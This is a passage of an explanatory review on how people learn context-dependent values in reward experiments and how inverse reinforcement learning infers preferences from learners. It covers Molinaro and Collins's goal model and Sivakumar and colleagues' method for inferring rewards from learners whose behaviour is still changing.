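When a pair has only two possible outcomes, the internal reward and the range-adapted reward are the same number. The 2018 mixture is therefore mathematically identical to Molinaro and Collins's model, as they acknowledge, and full range adaptation is the same model with ω fixed at 1. Comparing their model with full range adaptation on such pairs tests whether raw payoffs also matter, not whether people have goals. The results were mixed. Molinaro and Collins's model was the most likely model for more people than range adaptation was in the 2021 data (34% against 19%)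 and in Gold and colleagues' data (50% against 39%), but not in the 2018 data (45% against 52%). The last result conflicts with the original analysis of the same 60 people, in which the mixture clearly beat full range adaptation, so the outcome seems to depend on how researchers fit and compare the models.

To separate the two accounts, Molinaro and Collins ran a preregistered experiment with 50 people. It used two sets of three options, and the options in each set paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. Each set appeared in full 20 times. In the first set, the 50-point option also appeared 20 times against the 14-point option alone, so it was often the best choice on the screen. In the second set, it appeared 20 times against the 86-point option alone, so it was never the best choice. Range adaptation uses the lowest and highest payoffs of the whole set, so it values the two middle options equally.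 With the fitted ω of 0.46, the goal model values the middle option at 50 on the 100-point scale in the first set and at 27 in the second.

Participants chose the first middle option over the second 76% of the time. When they later estimated each option's value, they gave the first 56 points and the second 39, although both were worth 50. They also chose a 14-point option over the second middle option about a quarter of the time when the two were offered together. The preference replicated in a new sample of 55 people.

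This is good evidence that people judge an option against the others available at the time, but weaker evidence that they do so because of their goals. Range adaptation would make the same prediction if participants treated each pair on the screen as a separate context. Molinaro and Collins addressed this with a further 50 people by keeping the unavailable option and its outcome visible, and the preference remained. But they did not give any participants a different goal, and they left to future work a comparison with a similar model in which people learn from the rank of an outcome.

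Molinaro and Collins cite work by McDougle and colleagues in which abstract goals took on value after people had encoded them only once, and contributed to the brain signals involved in learning values. An outcome that was worth nothing before can therefore act as a reward because the current task makes it a target. Suppose the screen names a circle or a square as the target at random on each trial, and a person obtains the target 90% of the time. An analyst who gives each shape a fixed reward will find that the person seeks both equally often and conclude that they don't care which they get. As with the mice that appeared to switch goals in the labyrinth, the error comes from leaving out something the subject knows, in this case the current target.

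### Is a fitted value a preference?

In the 2021 experiment, participants chose correctly on 71% of trials in the 10-point pairs and 67% in the 1-point pairs. If we treat their learned values as equal to the average payoffs, a softmax needs an inverse temperature (β) of 0.18 per point to match the 10-point pairs and 1.42 to match the 1-point pairs. An analyst who fitted the pairs separately would conclude that a point mattered about eight times as much to people in the 1-point pairs. Neither estimate would predict people's choices in the transfer test, because a learner with accurate values prefers 2.5 points to 0.75 at any β above 0.

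Choices in the transfer test also depend on what people believe about the payoffs. Bavard and colleagues asked participants to pick the option with the highest value, and Molinaro and Collins's participants misjudged the payoffs when asked to estimate them as numbers. Much of the distortion therefore seems to come from what people believe the options pay, not from how much they want the payoff. Someone who believes that a 25-cent option is worth less than a 7.5-cent one can want money as much as anyone else. Mistaken beliefs about a task's rules also make it hard to infer what people value, but here the participants may understand the rules perfectly.

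The payoffs are also an imperfect standard. Participants in Molinaro and Collins's main experiment received a fixed $6, and the experimenters told them only that their points would be recorded. They could reasonably have aimed to pick the best symbol on each screen and ignored the total. Molinaro and Collins mention other possible goals, such as finishing quickly, moving as little as possible or choosing symbols that look nice. The 2018 experiment used monetary wins and losses and still produced reversals, so worthless points can't be the whole explanation.

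How much people rescale values also depends on how they expect to use them. Hayes and Wedell interrupted a learning task to ask some people how they felt about the options and others how much they expected each to pay. The people asked about payoffs later showed weaker context effects. Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022), in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, found that context effects shrank after people had faced choices between options from different contexts. A learned value is therefore best interpreted as specific to the kind of choice the task required. If someone has only ever chosen within pairs, the fitted values reflect which option in each pair is better, and we can't infer from them what the person would choose from a different set.

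### Inferring rewards from a learner

Some AI researchers assume a learning rule and infer the rewards from how the learner's behavior changes. This matters for any system that tries to help people who are still finding out what they like. Suppose someone orders dish A three times, tries dish B, and then orders B twice more. An assistant that assumes settled tastes would infer that the person likes both equally, because they ordered each three times. An assistant that assumes the person is still learning would infer that they prefer B, because they kept choosing it after trying both. But if the person just gets bored of a dish after three meals, the second inference is unfounded.

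Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, developed a method of this kind for artificial learners. The observer sees where the learner is and what it does, but not its rewards. The method assumes that the learner follows REINFORCE, the same rule that Ashwood and colleagues fitted to mice, and that the observer knows its learning rate. It then works backward:

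1. Group the learner's trajectories, meaning its successive runs through the environment, into bundles of neighboring runs.
2. Train a network on each bundle to copy the learner's policy at that stage.
3. Measure how the copied policy changed from one bundle to the next.
4. Train another network to find the rewards that would have made REINFORCE produce those changes.

For example, a learner that picks A half the time and gets a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.2, raises its log-odds of picking A by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. An observer who knows the learning rate and sees this rise can divide it by 0.2 × 0.5 to recover the reward of 1.

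The bundles have to be the right size. Sivakumar and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average squared error of the copied policy:

error ≤ 4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4L/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

B is the number of runs in a bundle, T the number of steps in each run, ε the most the policy can change between runs, γ the discount factor, and L a number that grows with the variety of policies considered. Larger bundles reduce the middle term because they contain more data, but raise the others because the learner changes within the bundle. With γ = 0.9, T = 100, L = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.07 for bundles of ten and 0.18 for bundles of fifty, compared with 0.20 for copying the policy from a single run. If the learner changed ten times as fast, the limit for bundles of ten would be 0.36, worse than for a single run. The proof also treats the policies in a bundle as independent, although each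 one depends on the one before it.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in simple motion-planning problems and report that it recovered their rewards effectively. Those agents learned by the assumed rule. What goes wrong with a different learner depends on the mistake:

- **Wrong learning rate.** If the observer in the example assumes a rate of 0.1, the inferred reward is 2 instead of 1. Every other reward doubles too, so the learner's order of preference survives.
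- **A learning rate that changes.** Suppose the true rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 during training while the observer assumes 0.1 throughout. A place worth 1 that the learner visited early will seem to be worth 2, and a place worth 3 that it visited late will seem to be worth 1.5. The order is now wrong. Geadah and Pillow's fits suggest that mice's learning rates do change during training.
- **A habit of repeating choices.** The inferred reward includes a bonus for every action, rewarded or not, as with the mice's negative baselines.

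The assumption that policies change slowly would also fit people poorly. In Collins and Frank's memory task, one correct answer can take a person from guessing to near certainty, so neighboring trials may come from very different policies.

Even a correct learner model would not recover the payoffs in the 2021 experiment. With an ω of 0.56, a participant learns from a 10-point win as if it were worth 1 and from a 1-point win as if it were worth 0.60. An accurate estimate of the participant's rewards would therefore put the larger win at 1.7 times the value of the smaller one, although it is ten times as many points.

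### What has been tested on people

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Barnes and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, with a reward function of 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But nobody knows the travelers' true rewards, so better routes don't show that the inferred preferences are right. The approach also assumes that people pursue their preferences well, given what they believe. A newcomer who takes the coast road because they haven't found the shortcut could be mistaken for someone who likes the view.

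Neither project validated its method on human learning data. Sivakumar and colleagues used known rewards, but their learners were artificial. The Google Maps work studied people, but it had no known rewards and no model of how people learn. The psychology experiments could supply the test because they have human learners and payoffs set by the experimenter. Researchers could give an algorithm the choices from the 2021 learning phase, hide the points, and have it infer what each outcome was worth.

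Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as success. An algorithm that recovered the point values would rank the 2.5-point option above the 0.75-point one, and so mispredict what most participants chose in the transfer test. An algorithm that predicted those choices would rank the options the other way and, if it chose on the participants' behalf, would earn them 1.75 fewer points each time.
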